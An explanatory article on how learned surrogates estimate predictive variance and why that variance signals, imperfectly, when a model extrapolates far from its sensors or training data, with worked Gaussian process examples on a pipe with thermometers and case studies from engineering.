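# Using rising predictive variance to detect extrapolation far from sensors in learned surrogates

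## Learned surrogates, sensors and predictive variance

A learned surrogate is a model fitted to data and used in place of something slow or missing, such as a simulator that takes hours per run or a thermometer at a spot where nobody installed one. Statisticians also call it an emulator. *Nonstationary Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2023), a survey of one family of these models, describes a surrogate as a stand-in for further computationally demanding simulations and states that its usefulness depends on a suitable estimate of its own uncertainty. This estimate matters because a surrogate returns a number for every query, however far the query is from any data, and the number alone doesn't show how well the data support it. The usual way to judge this is predictive variance, a second output that gives the model's own estimate of how widely the true value may scatter around the prediction.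 It should rise where the data run out.

### A pipe with five thermometers

For example, an operator may want to know the wall temperature at every point along a ten-metre metal pipe carrying hot water, but have only five thermometers, at 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8 metres from the inlet. They read 78, 76, 74, 68 and 66 °C. The operator fits a smooth curve to these readings, and that curve is the surrogate. It gives about 71 °C at 5 metres and about 63 °C at 10 metres.

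Each thermometer position is a training input, meaning a point where someone measured the true output, give or take instrument error. Five readings do not determine the whole curve. If a flange at 5 metres has lost its insulation, the wall there could be ten degrees colder than the curve predicts while the readings at 3 and 7 metres barely move. *Learning to Reconstruct Temperature Field from Sparse Observations with Implicit Physics Priors* (2025) calls the general problem ill-posed because the readings are too few to determine the whole field. People still reconstruct fields from sparse readings, often with some success. *Reconstructing Unobservable Temperature Fields via Simulation-Aided Intelligent Sensing* (2026) used a neural network to turn such readings into two-dimensional temperature maps, each with a matching map of uncertainty. The network captured small heated regions better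 than kriging, the geostatisticians' name for Gaussian process regression.

In the other common case, there is no physical sensor, and a neural network learns from finished simulations to replace the simulator. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues at NVIDIA studied several such networks for computer-aided engineering (CAE). One set learned from 3,252 simulated cars to predict the air pressure and friction over a car's surface. Another learned from 135 simulated crashes to predict how a car body deforms, given the thickness of 33 parts of its front end. Each training input is a complete design, either a car shape or a list of 33 thicknesses, so the gaps in the training data lie between designs.

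The source of the data affects which gaps to expect. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins*, point out that the same learning algorithms can be used on simulation data and sensor data, but that sensor data are often noisy, incomplete and indirect. Data from a plant under automatic control may also cover only a narrow part of the feasible range, with few examples of the abnormal conditions in which an operator most needs accurate predictions.

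Many networks for temperature maps take the sensor readings as input, not a position, and return the whole field at once. Each training input is the full set of readings from a past or simulated case. A spot three metres from any thermometer may then be well covered, because the simulations supplied the true temperature there, while an unusual pattern of readings is unlike the training data even when the network predicts temperatures at the thermometers. Anyone building a warning based on distance from data therefore first has to establish what the model's input is.

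### Between the thermometers and beyond the last one

The textbook distinction between interpolation and extrapolation rests on the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training inputs. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) defines interpolation as prediction inside the hull and extrapolation as prediction outside it but still on the line, plane or space that the points span. In one dimension the hull is just a segment. For the pipe it runs from 1 to 8 metres, so a prediction at 5 metres is interpolation and one at 10 metres is extrapolation. (The paper has a separate word, hyperpolation, for a query off the line altogether, such as the underside of the pipe when every thermometer sits on top.)

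This definition is a poor guide to where a surrogate will have trouble. The point at 5 metres counts as "inside" although it is two metres from the nearest thermometer, while the point at 8.2 metres counts as "outside" although it is only twenty centimetres from one. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that a model may do better just outside the hull than in a thinly covered part of its interior, though it adds that points outside are harder in most practical cases. For a warning, it is more useful to define extrapolation as prediction outside the region that the training inputs actually cover. A wide gap between training inputs raises the same problem.

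The gap and the open end are still worth treating separately, because readings constrain the curve from both sides in the gap but from only one side past 8 metres. Methods for estimating variance also behave differently in the two regions. *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression Using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* (2020) fitted models to a cubic curve with a stretch of training inputs missing from the middle. A Gaussian process gave suitably higher variance in the gap, but several other methods gave far too little. A method that behaves well past the last sensor may therefore still underestimate variance between sensors.

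With many inputs, the hull is no longer useful. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) cite a theorem for points spread uniformly in a ball of *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull unless the number of training points exceeds roughly 2^(*d*/2)/*d*. For 33 thicknesses that is about 2,800 simulations, and the crash network had 135. The figure is only a rough guide, because the theorem describes a limit and crash designs fill a box rather than a ball. But a twentyfold shortfall leaves little doubt that nearly every new crash design lies outside the hull, even if each thickness is well within the sampled range. The researchers found a similar pattern in the internal features of a trained image classifier. When they kept thirty of those features, only 14% of test images fell inside the hull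 for a set of handwritten digits, and 1% or fewer for two sets of photographs. Since image classifiers work well regardless, they conclude that being outside the hull does not by itself predict poor accuracy.

Distance has to be measured in some space. Along the pipe, it is measured in metres. Between crash designs, it combines 33 differences in thickness, and a person or a fitting procedure has to set how much a millimetre in one part counts relative to a millimetre in another. Between car shapes, there may be no natural scale. Tangsali and colleagues trained on cars with a sloping rear and tested on cars with other rear ends, and they describe the difference as one of category, without a calibrated distance.

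Distance can also be measured between a neural network's internal features, the lists of numbers it computes on the way from input to output. One of the methods that Tangsali and colleagues tested does this. If the network maps a car unlike those in the training data onto features that the training cars already occupy, the measured distance is small and the variance need not rise. Distance also doesn't track difficulty very closely. The crash designs that were hardest to predict did not necessarily have unusual thicknesses.

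### The two parts of the variance

The square root of predictive variance is the predictive standard deviation, which has the same units as the prediction. If errors follow a normal distribution and the estimate is right, the true value lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the prediction 95% of the time. Tangsali and colleagues write the predictive variance *V* at an input *x* as a sum, which follows from the law of total variance in probability theory:

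$$V(x) = V_{\text{epistemic}}(x) + V_{\text{residual}}(x)$$

The epistemic variance, the first term on the right, is the spread at *x* of the curves reasonably compatible with the five readings. It comes from lack of data and should shrink when relevant data arrive. The residual variance is the scatter that would remain around the best available curve with ample data, due to measurement noise or detail the model cannot represent.

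*Data-driven modeling for flow reconstruction from sparse temperature measurements* (2025) uses a noise figure from earlier work for K-type thermocouples, a common type of electrical thermometer, in which two standard deviations equal 2.30 K. One standard deviation is then 1.15 K, and the residual variance is 1.32 K². Suppose the compatible curves spread with a standard deviation of 0.8 K at 2 metres and 3 K at 5 metres. The total variance is 0.64 + 1.32 = 1.96 K² at 2 metres and 9 + 1.32 = 10.32 K² at 5 metres, which gives predictive standard deviations of 1.4 K and 3.2 K. Better thermometers would reduce the 1.32 K² in both places, but substantially reducing the 9 K² requires a reading from somewhere in the gap.

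The word "relevant" matters in the definition of epistemic variance because data from the wrong place may not reduce it. Young (2026) demonstrates this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* with an example in which all the training data come from one of two places, where the outcomes are coin flips. A hidden bit fixes the outcome at the other place but has no influence on the flips. No amount of data from the first place reduces the uncertainty about the second, which stays at exactly one bit, but a single observation at the second place removes it. On the pipe, the hidden bit could be whether the flange at 5 metres still has its insulation, which a million readings at 3 metres would not reveal. Young's practical objection is that a single epistemic number does not show whether to collect more data or different data.

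Much of the literature calls the two parts epistemic and aleatoric, and the word "aleatoric" causes confusion. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as randomness in the data-generating process that is irreducible within the chosen modelling framework. But a model that is too simple also leaves errors that more data won't remove. *Position* (2025), a paper on measuring uncertainty in language models, describes two schools of thought on how to classify those errors. One counts everything left over within the chosen class of models as aleatoric; the other objects that a better class of models would remove some of it. "Residual" avoids the dispute because it names what is left over without assigning a cause.

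In surrogates of simulators, residual variance often comes from model error. *Historical Perspective*, a textbook chapter on surrogates, notes that many numerical solvers are deterministic, while field observations are noisy. If the solver gives the same pressures each time for the same car, there is no randomness for the residual variance to describe. Instead, the network blurs some sharp feature of the flow, and the fitting procedure records the typical size of the error as variance. Tangsali and colleagues interpret their residual variance this way. *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime* (2024) treats this as misspecification, meaning that no setting of the model's parameters can reproduce the true function.

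*Active learning for efficiently training emulators of computationally expensive mathematical models* (2018) treats its deterministic simulator as noise-free but lists reasons to include noise in other cases. Some simulators draw random samples internally, so their outputs carry a sampling error that bigger runs reduce. Some researchers also add a small noise term to a deterministic problem only to keep the computation stable.

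Only the epistemic part can therefore serve as a signal of missing data. A fitting procedure learns the residual variance from errors at the training inputs. Far from those inputs, the residual variance is either the same constant as everywhere else or another extrapolated output. A high value in a well-sampled region points to noise or to a model that is too coarse, and more samples there will not reduce it. The residual part can also be much larger than the epistemic part. In the car study, the epistemic standard deviation of the Gaussian process method was about 9.6% of the total standard deviation, or roughly 1% of the total variance, so an alarm on total variance would mostly track model error. The residual part did rise a little for some unfamiliar cars, which helped to identify them, but its construction does not guarantee such a rise.

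Calibration is a separate matter. It means agreement between stated uncertainty and observed error, and engineers often obtain it by rescaling on held-out data, cases that they kept out of training. They take the error *e* and the predicted standard deviation σ at each of *n* held-out points and compute

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}}$$

and then multiply every predicted standard deviation by *s*. If errors typically run to twice the stated figure, *s* is about 2. Tangsali and colleagues reserved 100 cars for this, all with the same type of rear end as the training cars. The factor repairs the overall scale on cases like those. It multiplies the variance in the gap and the variance beside a thermometer by the same amount, so it cannot make the gap stand out any more than it did before.

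### From high variance to large error

A warning based on predictive variance depends on two inferences, which are not equally strong. The first is that high variance at a point means data are lacking there, and the second is that this lack of data means the error may be large.

For a Gaussian process, high epistemic variance reliably indicates missing data, provided the model's settings are held fixed. *Many-Body Coarse-Grained Interactions using Gaussian Approximation Potentials* (2016) notes that the variance then depends only on the positions of the training and query points, not on the observed values. Replacing the five pipe readings with any other five numbers would therefore leave the variance at 5 metres unchanged. The variance in effect measures distance from the data, and far from any data it approaches the model's prior variance. High variance is a less reliable sign of missing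 data for neural networks, because the spread between several trained networks can reflect how they were trained as much as what data they lacked.

The link from missing data to large error is insecure because the predictive variance does not depend on the readings, so it cannot show whether the curve is wrong. The prediction at 5 metres may be off by half a degree if the whole pipe is soundly insulated, or by ten degrees if there is a bare flange. The predictive standard deviation is 3.2 K in both cases. Inferring error from distance requires an assumption about how quickly temperature varies along the pipe, and the five readings test that assumption only at the thermometers' locations.

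The reverse inference, from low variance to small error, is even riskier. Tangsali and colleagues warn that a familiar input may produce a large error, and a Gaussian process can be wrong right beside its sensors. If its noise parameter is too low, the curve passes through every faulty reading and the variance there shrinks almost to zero.

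## Why predictions fail where sensors are sparse

A surrogate's predictions away from its training inputs depend on assumptions as well as data, and they can be wrong for several reasons, some of which act together.

### Two profiles for one set of readings

Join the five readings with straight lines and call the result profile A. For profile B, subtract from it a dip centred on the uninsulated flange,

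$$d(x) = 10\,\exp\left(-\frac{(x-5)^2}{2 \times 0.4^2}\right)$$

with *x* in metres and *d* in degrees Celsius.

| Position (m) | Thermometer (°C) | Profile A (°C) | Profile B (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| 2 | 76 | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| 3 | 74 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| 4 | none | 72.5 | 72.1 |
| 5 | none | 71.0 | 61.0 |
| 6 | none | 69.5 | 69.1 |
| 7 | 68 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| 8 | 66 | 66.0 | 66.0 |

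At 3 and 7 metres the two profiles differ by 0.00004 °C, about thirty thousand times less than the noise of a K-type thermocouple. A fitting procedure that scores curves only by their distance from the readings would therefore give both nearly the same score. A dip of twenty degrees, or a hot spot, could fit the readings just as well.

The same construction works past the last thermometer. The polynomial (*x*−1)(*x*−2)(*x*−3)(*x*−7)(*x*−8) equals zero at all five thermometers, so adding any multiple of it to a curve leaves the fit unchanged. Adding one hundredth of it raises the curve by 1.4 °C at 5 metres and by 30 °C at 10 metres. Polynomials are an extreme case because they grow so fast, but they illustrate how little the readings constrain a curve where they are all on one side.

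Fitting software returns one of the curves that fit the readings, and the choice of model largely determines which. Kumar (2025), in *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering*, trained three neural networks of the same size on 20 synthetic readings of how far a building's foundation settled over its first two years. The input was time, so the region without readings was the future. The networks differed only in their activation function, the fixed nonlinear curve that each unit applies to its input. All three matched the readings to within 2 to 3 mm. At year 10, when the true settlement was 99.3 mm, one network predicted about 290 mm and the other two about 60 mm.

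The formula that generated the data gives 63 mm at year 2, so the two low predictions amount to no further ground movement after the readings stopped. The high one implies a steady rate of roughly 28 mm a year after year 2, when the true rate was 18 mm a year and falling. This modest error in slope at the edge of the data was barely visible in the fit, but it accumulated over eight years.

Adding a physical law narrows the choice, but only where the training procedure enforces it. Kumar also trained a network on ten readings of a damped oscillator. It fitted the readings but diverged from the true motion between them. Kumar then made it a physics-informed neural network by adding a penalty for violating the oscillator's equation at 30 points between 0 and 1 second. The network recovered the true motion over that second. Its prediction drifted after 1 second, and the oscillation had disappeared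 by 2 seconds, although the equation still applied.

### What the model puts in the gap

A Gaussian process treats the unknown function as random. Its kernel is a rule that sets the correlation between any two points, and its length scale sets how fast that correlation fades with distance. Leaving out instrument noise, its prediction at *x* is

$$\mu(x) = m + \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top} K^{-1} (\mathbf{y} - m)$$

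where **y** lists the readings, *m* is the assumed mean, *K* holds the covariances between pairs of sensors and **k**(*x*) holds the covariances between *x* and each sensor. Under the usual kernels the entries of **k**(*x*) shrink towards zero far from every sensor. The prediction then returns to *m*, as the variance returns to its prior value.

If the operator sets *m* to the average reading, 72.4 °C, and uses a common bell-shaped kernel with a length scale of 1 metre, the model predicts 68.7 °C at 9 metres and 71.6 °C at 10 metres. The pipe therefore seems to warm up again after the last thermometer, even though the water is losing heat. At 5 metres, two length scales from the nearest reading, the model predicts 72.4 °C, which is the assumed mean. If *m* were a sloping line instead of a constant, the prediction would return to that line. That is more sensible here, but the line is still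 an assumption.

Neural networks have no explicit mean to return to, and people long regarded their behaviour far from data as arbitrary. Two papers found regularities in it. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied ReLU networks, the type that produced Kumar's 290 mm. Units in these networks output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged, so the network's output is piecewise linear. They proved that, in very wide networks with two layers, the slope settles to a constant along any line leading away from the origin. In experiments with many other sizes, the predictions became almost perfectly linear close to the edge of the training data. The networks could therefore extrapolate a linear function if the training data covered all directions, but they failed on quadratics, cosines and square roots.

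In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), Kang, Setlur and colleagues reported a different pattern in deep networks for images and text. As inputs became less familiar, the outputs drifted towards a constant, often close to the best single answer to give for every input. For a network trained on squared error, that answer is the average training output. They traced the drift to features in the later layers, which shrink when an input is unfamiliar, so that the network's fixed bias terms dominate the output. They also found exceptions, including inputs deliberately altered to fool the network.

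The two results probably don't conflict. Xu and colleagues moved the inputs further and further from the origin, whereas many of the unfamiliar inputs in the later paper were rotated, noisy or hand-drawn images with pixel values in the ordinary range. Asking a surrogate for a prediction far down the pipe is like the test Xu and colleagues ran, while giving it an unusual combination of individually plausible readings is closer to the later paper's.

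*Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) covers the other two activation functions in Kumar's test, tanh and sigmoid, which both flatten out for large inputs. It contains a proof that the output of a network using either one approaches a constant exponentially fast as its input grows, which accounts for the 60 mm plateau.

Many current networks also include layer normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's values to a standard size. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that a very wide network with one such step anywhere has a bounded average output, however far the input lies from the data. Without the step, some training sets make the output grow without limit. The researchers also tested small networks on points from a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. The plain network continued the trend at the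 edge of the data, while the normalised ones soon levelled off. Continuing the trend is correct for the straight line, so normalisation limits how extreme a prediction can become but does not make it accurate. The guarantee also depends on how training proceeds, since the researchers showed that some normalised networks that fit the data equally well still give arbitrarily large outputs.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, add a useful formula for the gap between sensors. If a straight piece spans a gap of width *h* and meets the true curve at both ends, its error inside the gap is at most

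$$\frac{h^2}{8}\,\max |f''|$$

where *f''* is the curvature of the true function. For the same curvature, the four-metre gap on the pipe allows sixteen times the error of a one-metre gap. The formula doesn't settle how large the error is, because the maximum curvature inside the gap is unknown for the same reason that the temperature is. Rocha and colleagues found that trained networks usually did worse than this. They also fitted a parabola with a network of twelve units, which can bend in at most twelve places. Raising the number of training points from 5 to 150 cut the error about eightfold, while the number of bends in use rose only from ten to twelve. The extra data mostly improved where the bends went, and an empty gap provides no such guidance.

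A network can behave differently from what the shape of a single unit suggests. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, rises in a straight line on one side and fades to zero on the other, but a GELU network that Rocha and colleagues measured diverged from the true function on both sides.

Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, give conditions under which extrapolation provably works. The function must be holomorphic, which means extremely smooth, and the training inputs must be spread evenly over a box. For suitable model classes, the error in a larger box then keeps falling as training data accumulate, however the queries are distributed there. The smoother the function is in a given input, the further the larger box can extend in that direction. They argue that many quantities computed from physical equations meet such conditions. In their experiments on aircraft wing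 weight and fluid flow, more data also reduced the error outside the training range, though more slowly than inside it. These results describe what happens as data accumulate, and five thermometers supply very little data. They also give little support for extrapolating near an uninsulated flange, because the conditions allow less extrapolation when a local feature is sharper.

### When the unseen region behaves differently

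A model's assumptions may hold where there is data and fail elsewhere. If the pipe leaves the building at 8.5 metres, its wall beyond that point loses heat to the open air, and indoor readings don't reflect this. The problem is milder for surrogates of simulators, because the equations stay the same even though the dominant term changes.

Fernández-García, Modestino and Maldonado (2026), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks as Fast Surrogate Models for Electrochemical Flow Reactors*, measured how unevenly this plays out. Their inputs were operating conditions as well as positions and times, with no physical sensors. The average error inside the training range was about 1%. They then pushed one condition at a time past the top of its range, by up to twice the width of that range:

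| Condition pushed beyond its range | Growth in average error |
|---|---|
| Anodic overpotential | 27.7 times |
| Flow velocity | 2.34 times |
| Diffusivity | 2.34 times |
| Inlet concentration | 1.31 times |
| Temperature | 1.16 times |

Overpotential is the extra voltage that drives the reaction, and the reaction rate depends on it exponentially. The training data stopped at 0.3 volts, and the test data ran up to 0.9. At 300 kelvin, the exponential factor is roughly 110,000 times as large at 0.9 volts as at 0.3. A predictive variance that rose equally with distance in every direction would therefore overstate the risk of extrapolating in temperature and badly understate it for overpotential.

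Other simulator surrogates also extrapolate unevenly. *Fast Surrogate Modeling of Excitable and Oscillatory FitzHugh-Nagumo Dynamics* (2026) tested a network trained on a simplified model of nerve impulses. When the diffusion coefficients were 50 to 60% above the training range, the error in the main variable rose from 0.07% to 3.4%. When a recovery parameter was below its training range, the network was more accurate than it was within the range. In *Neural Operators for Design-Space Surrogate Modeling of Tendon-Actuated Continuum Robots* (2026), accuracy improved slightly for robot designs just outside the training range, then declined farther out. The paper attributes such differences to the physics of the robot.

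Predictions can also fail without a change of regime. *One Operator to Rule Them All?* (2026) kept the governing equation fixed and shifted only the simulated field's average value along its boundary. The learned solver's error grew smoothly as that average moved further in either direction.

### Fourteen accelerometers on a ferry quay

For physical sensors, the most direct test is to remove a real one and see how well the others predict its readings. *Digital twin for virtual sensing of ferry quays* (Sibille, Nord and Cicirello, 2025) does this at Magerholm in Norway, on a steel ramp about 15 metres long and 9 wide that vehicles cross between the quay and the ferry. Engineers would like to know how the ramp shakes at the points where docking ferries strike it, but water, traffic and the ferries make many of those points unsuitable for a permanent sensor.

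Sibille and colleagues' digital twin, a computer model updated with measurements from the structure, has a physical part and a statistical part. For the physical part, they adjusted a structural model of the ramp to match measured vibrations and reduced it to its seven most influential modes, or patterns of vibration, with frequencies up to about 10 hertz. The statistical part represents the unknown force of the ferry as a Gaussian process in time. A Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate as measurements arrive, combines both parts with the accelerometer readings. They assumed that the ramp's properties stayed constant during the impact, which they acknowledge is a strong simplification, because the ramp comes to rest on the ferry.

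Fourteen accelerometers, S1 to S14, recorded one impact. Each sensor's acceleration was then estimated from the other thirteen and compared with its own measurement. At most positions the typical error was below 150 mm/s². It was somewhat higher at the ends of the instrumented beams, where a sensor has fewer neighbours, and clearly higher at S7 and S8 on the front beam, near the presumed point of impact.

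S8 was the worst of the fourteen. The twin's estimate of the peak's timing there was reasonably good, but its estimate of the height was wrong, and it missed much of the vibration above about 20 hertz. Sibille and colleagues also report a similarity score, the squared correlation between the estimated and measured signals, as a percentage. At S8 it was about 10%, which is a correlation of roughly 0.3. In a second impact, recorded with a different set of sensors, the score was 76% at one position and 22% at another on the front beam.

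They suggest two explanations for the loss at S7 and S8. One is ill-conditioning, in which small errors in the readings or the model turn into large errors in the estimate. Leaving out S7 or S8 makes this more likely, because most of the remaining sensors are some distance from the blow. The other is that S7 and S8 sit on lengthwise beams that carry no other sensor. If the connections between beams transmit little motion, sensors on parallel beams provide little information about how these beams shake, however near they are. The test can't separate the two explanations, because both apply to the same two positions. An extra sensor on one of those beams, well back from the front, would help separate them.

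In a simulated version of the test, Sibille and colleagues applied an artificial blow to the structural model and searched for the sensors that best predicted S8. Five well-placed sensors did nearly as well as thirteen. But when they used the same five positions with the real recording, the similarity score at S8 fell from about 10% to 3.64%. The structural model had generated both the simulated data and the estimate, so removing sensors in the simulation exposed little mismatch between the physics and the model.

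### When an optimiser picks the query

The pipe operator asks about 5 metres because there is a flange there, which is unrelated to the surrogate's errors. An optimiser searching for the best design picks the one with the highest predicted score. Since that score is the true score plus the surrogate's error, the optimiser tends to pick a design whose score the surrogate overestimates. If a thousand designs were equally good and the errors were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03, the winner's score would be overestimated by about 0.1 on average. The problem is worse in sparse regions, where errors are larger and there is no nearby data to correct them.

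Wang, Tan Jerome and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sensor Placement for Hydrogen Leak Detection in Enclosed Infrastructure*, ran into this problem while deciding where to put 15 hydrogen detectors on the ceiling of an underground garage. They simulated 180 leaks and scored each layout on how many leaks it detected, how soon, and how well it covered the floor, with a deduction for impractical positions. Each training input for the surrogate was a whole layout. The 800 training layouts came from an earlier search, and most were concentrated where that search had found good scores.

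The optimiser then moved the detectors to raise the predicted score, which led it into regions with few training layouts. When Wang and colleagues checked the resulting layout against the simulated leaks, it scored 0.11 lower than predicted. The earlier search had improved on a plain rectangular grid of detectors by only 0.04, from 0.782 to 0.826. The error was more than twice that improvement, and Wang and colleagues describe the layout as effectively useless.

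Their main remedy was a trust region. Each run of the optimiser started from a layout, usually one that had already scored well in simulation, and incurred a growing penalty for moving more than 5 metres from it. With this and some smaller changes, the gap between the predicted and simulated scores shrank to 0.017, with the simulated score now the higher of the two. The final layout scored 0.8165 and detected 172 of the 180 leaks, one fewer than the earlier search. The optimisation took under a minute instead of more than two hours, though the surrogate depended on layouts from that longer search. Wang and colleagues scored the final layout against the simulated leaks before reporting it, so the published result does not rest on the surrogate's prediction.

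## Computing the variance from sensor positions with a Gaussian process

Wang and colleagues measured the error of their hydrogen surrogate by running the simulator again. An operator with a few thermometers on a pipe has no simulator, so any warning of error has to come from the model. A Gaussian process provides one through a formula that uses the sensor positions and a few settings to compute the standard deviation of its prediction at every point on the pipe.

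*Kriging Interpolation* (Goovaerts, 2019) traces the method to the 1950s, when the South African mining engineer Danie Krige was valuing gold deposits from a limited number of samples. The French mathematician Georges Matheron worked out the theory about a decade later, and geostatisticians named the method after Krige. Statisticians then applied it to computer experiments, where each data point is a finished simulation. *Kernel Model Validation* (Ngom, 2025) cites Sacks, Schiller and Welch (1989) for this use. According to the textbook chapter *Gaussian Process Regression*, users of deterministic simulators liked the method because its curve passes exactly through the finished runs and its variance grows between them.

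### The formulas and the steps

With instrument noise of standard deviation σₙ, the prediction and its variance at a point *x* are

$$\mu(x) = m(x) + \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}\left(K + \sigma_n^2 I\right)^{-1}(\mathbf{y} - \mathbf{m})$$

$$V(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}\left(K + \sigma_n^2 I\right)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x)$$

The readings **y** and the covariances *K* and **k**(*x*) are defined as before. The list **m** gives the assumed mean at each sensor, and *I* is the identity matrix, so σₙ² is added only to the diagonal of *K*. The prior variance is *k*(*x*,*x*). The term subtracted from it is the variance that the sensors remove, which is large when the temperature at *x* correlates strongly with the temperature at one or more sensors. The inverse matrix prevents double counting, so two thermometers side by side remove little more variance than one. *V* is the epistemic variance of the wall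 temperature, and a new thermometer reading at *x* has variance *V* + σₙ².

The covariances come from the kernel. The most common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, also called the Gaussian or RBF kernel,

$$k(x,x') = \tau^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where τ is the prior standard deviation and ℓ the length scale. To get from sensor positions to a map of the variance, the operator takes four steps:

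1. Choose a mean function and a kernel.
2. Fit the length scale, the prior variance and the noise to the readings, or set them from knowledge of the pipe and the instruments.
3. Build the matrix *K* + σₙ²*I* from the sensor positions and invert it.
4. Evaluate *V* on a fine grid of points and plot its square root.

For step 2, most software maximises the likelihood, which is the probability density that the model assigns to the actual readings. Writing *C* for *K* + σₙ²*I* and *n* for the number of readings, its logarithm is

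$$\log p(\mathbf{y}) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{m})^{\top} C^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{m}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det C - \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi$$

The first term penalises settings under which the readings would be surprising, and the second penalises settings so flexible that almost any readings would fit. *Gaussian Process Regression* gives an example with 16 noisy readings of a sine wave. The fitted noise was 1.24 when the true value was 1, and the fitted prior standard deviation was 2.30, close to the 2.5 that suits the wave's height. According to the chapter, length scale and noise can trade off against each other. With a short length scale, the model can fit noise as rapid change in the curve, and with a long one it can treat rapid change as noise.

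Step 3 can fail numerically. With the squared-exponential kernel, neighbouring sensors produce nearly identical rows in *K*, and a computer can't invert the matrix accurately. *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel* (Karvonen and Oates, 2026) gives an example with 21 equally spaced points on a unit interval and a length scale of 2. The condition number, which measures how much the inversion amplifies rounding errors, exceeds 10²⁴, whereas double-precision arithmetic can handle only up to somewhere between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰. Software avoids this problem by adding a small number, called a nugget, to the diagonal, as though the data were slightly noisy. The popular packages GPy and GPyTorch default to 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶, respectively.

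Programs also differ in how they define the length-scale parameter. *Gaussian Process Regression* uses exp(−*d*²/θ) for two points a distance *d* apart, so θ = 2ℓ², where ℓ is the length scale. An operator who wants a length scale of 2 metres and enters 2 in a program that uses this form gets 1 metre.

### Two thermometers worked through

Suppose that the pipe has only two thermometers, at 0 and 2 metres. Take the squared-exponential kernel with no noise, a prior standard deviation of 5 °C and a length scale of 1 metre. The prior variance is then 25 °C². The covariance between the two sensors is 25 × exp(−2²/2) = 3.38, and the covariance between a query at 1 metre and either sensor is 25 × exp(−1²/2) = 15.16. The variance at 1 metre is therefore

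$$V(1) = 25 - \begin{pmatrix}15.16 & 15.16\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}25 & 3.38\\ 3.38 & 25\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}15.16\\ 15.16\end{pmatrix} = 25 - \frac{2\times 15.16^2}{25+3.38} = 25 - 16.20 = 8.80$$

and its square root is 2.97 °C. The shortcut in the middle works because the query is equally far from both sensors. The same calculation at other points, and with a length scale of 2 metres, gives these standard deviations:

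| Position (m) | Length scale 1 m (°C) | Length scale 2 m (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sensor) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.97 | 0.87 |
| 2 (sensor) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.96 | 1.94 |
| 4 | 4.95 | 3.70 |
| 6 | 5.00 | 4.93 |

Adding the 1.15 °C noise of a K-type thermocouple increases the standard deviation most at the sensors. With the 1-metre length scale, the standard deviation at a sensor rises from zero to 1.12 °C, while at 1 metre away it rises only from 2.97 to 3.09 °C.

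### Where the variance stops rising

Between 4 and 6 metres the first column barely changes, because it has almost reached the prior standard deviation of 5 °C. It is still 5.00 at 10 metres and at 100. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026), which attaches a Gaussian process to each leaf of a decision tree, relies on this return to the prior to prevent overconfident extrapolation.

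A predictive variance can be judged by how far it lies below its ceiling, the prior variance. *Trustworthy Prediction with Gaussian Process Knowledge Scores* (2025) does this by scoring each prediction by the fraction of the prior variance that the data remove. With the 1-metre length scale, the two thermometers remove 65% of the prior variance at 1 metre, 37% at 3 metres and 2% at 4 metres. Beyond that, the score shows only that the model has no local information, and it is nearly the same at 6 metres as at 60.

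The error has no such ceiling. Suppose the thermometers read 80 and 76 °C, the wall keeps cooling by 2 °C per metre, and the operator sets the mean to a constant 78 °C:

| Position (m) | True temperature (°C) | Prediction, constant mean (°C) | Error (°C) | Standard deviation, constant mean (°C) | Standard deviation, estimated line (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74 | 76.6 | 2.6 | 3.96 | 6.1 |
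| 4 | 72 | 77.7 | 5.7 | 4.95 | 11.1 |
| 6 | 68 | 78.0 | 10.0 | 5.00 | 17.6 |
| 10 | 60 | 78.0 | 18.0 | 5.00 | 30.2 |

The error is well within one standard deviation at 3 metres but is 3.6 standard deviations at 10 metres. Under a normal distribution, an error at least that large would occur about three times in ten thousand.

The remedy is to include a trend in the mean function. If the operator fixes the line at 80 − 2*x*, the prediction becomes exact in this example, but the standard deviation stays at 5.00 °C because the formula treats the line as certain. It would stay there even if the pipe left the building at 8.5 metres and the line no longer held. If the operator instead estimates the line from the readings, which geostatisticians call universal kriging, the variance gains a term for the uncertainty in the line. The last column of the table includes this term, which keeps growing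 with distance. It is so large here because two thermometers two metres apart give little information about the slope. More readings would give a more precise slope and slow the growth. This version still assumes that the trend is a straight line.

Estimating a constant mean, as in ordinary kriging, also adds a term to the predictive variance, but this term levels off far from the sensors. On this pipe, it raises the upper limit of the predictive standard deviation from 5 to 6.3 °C.

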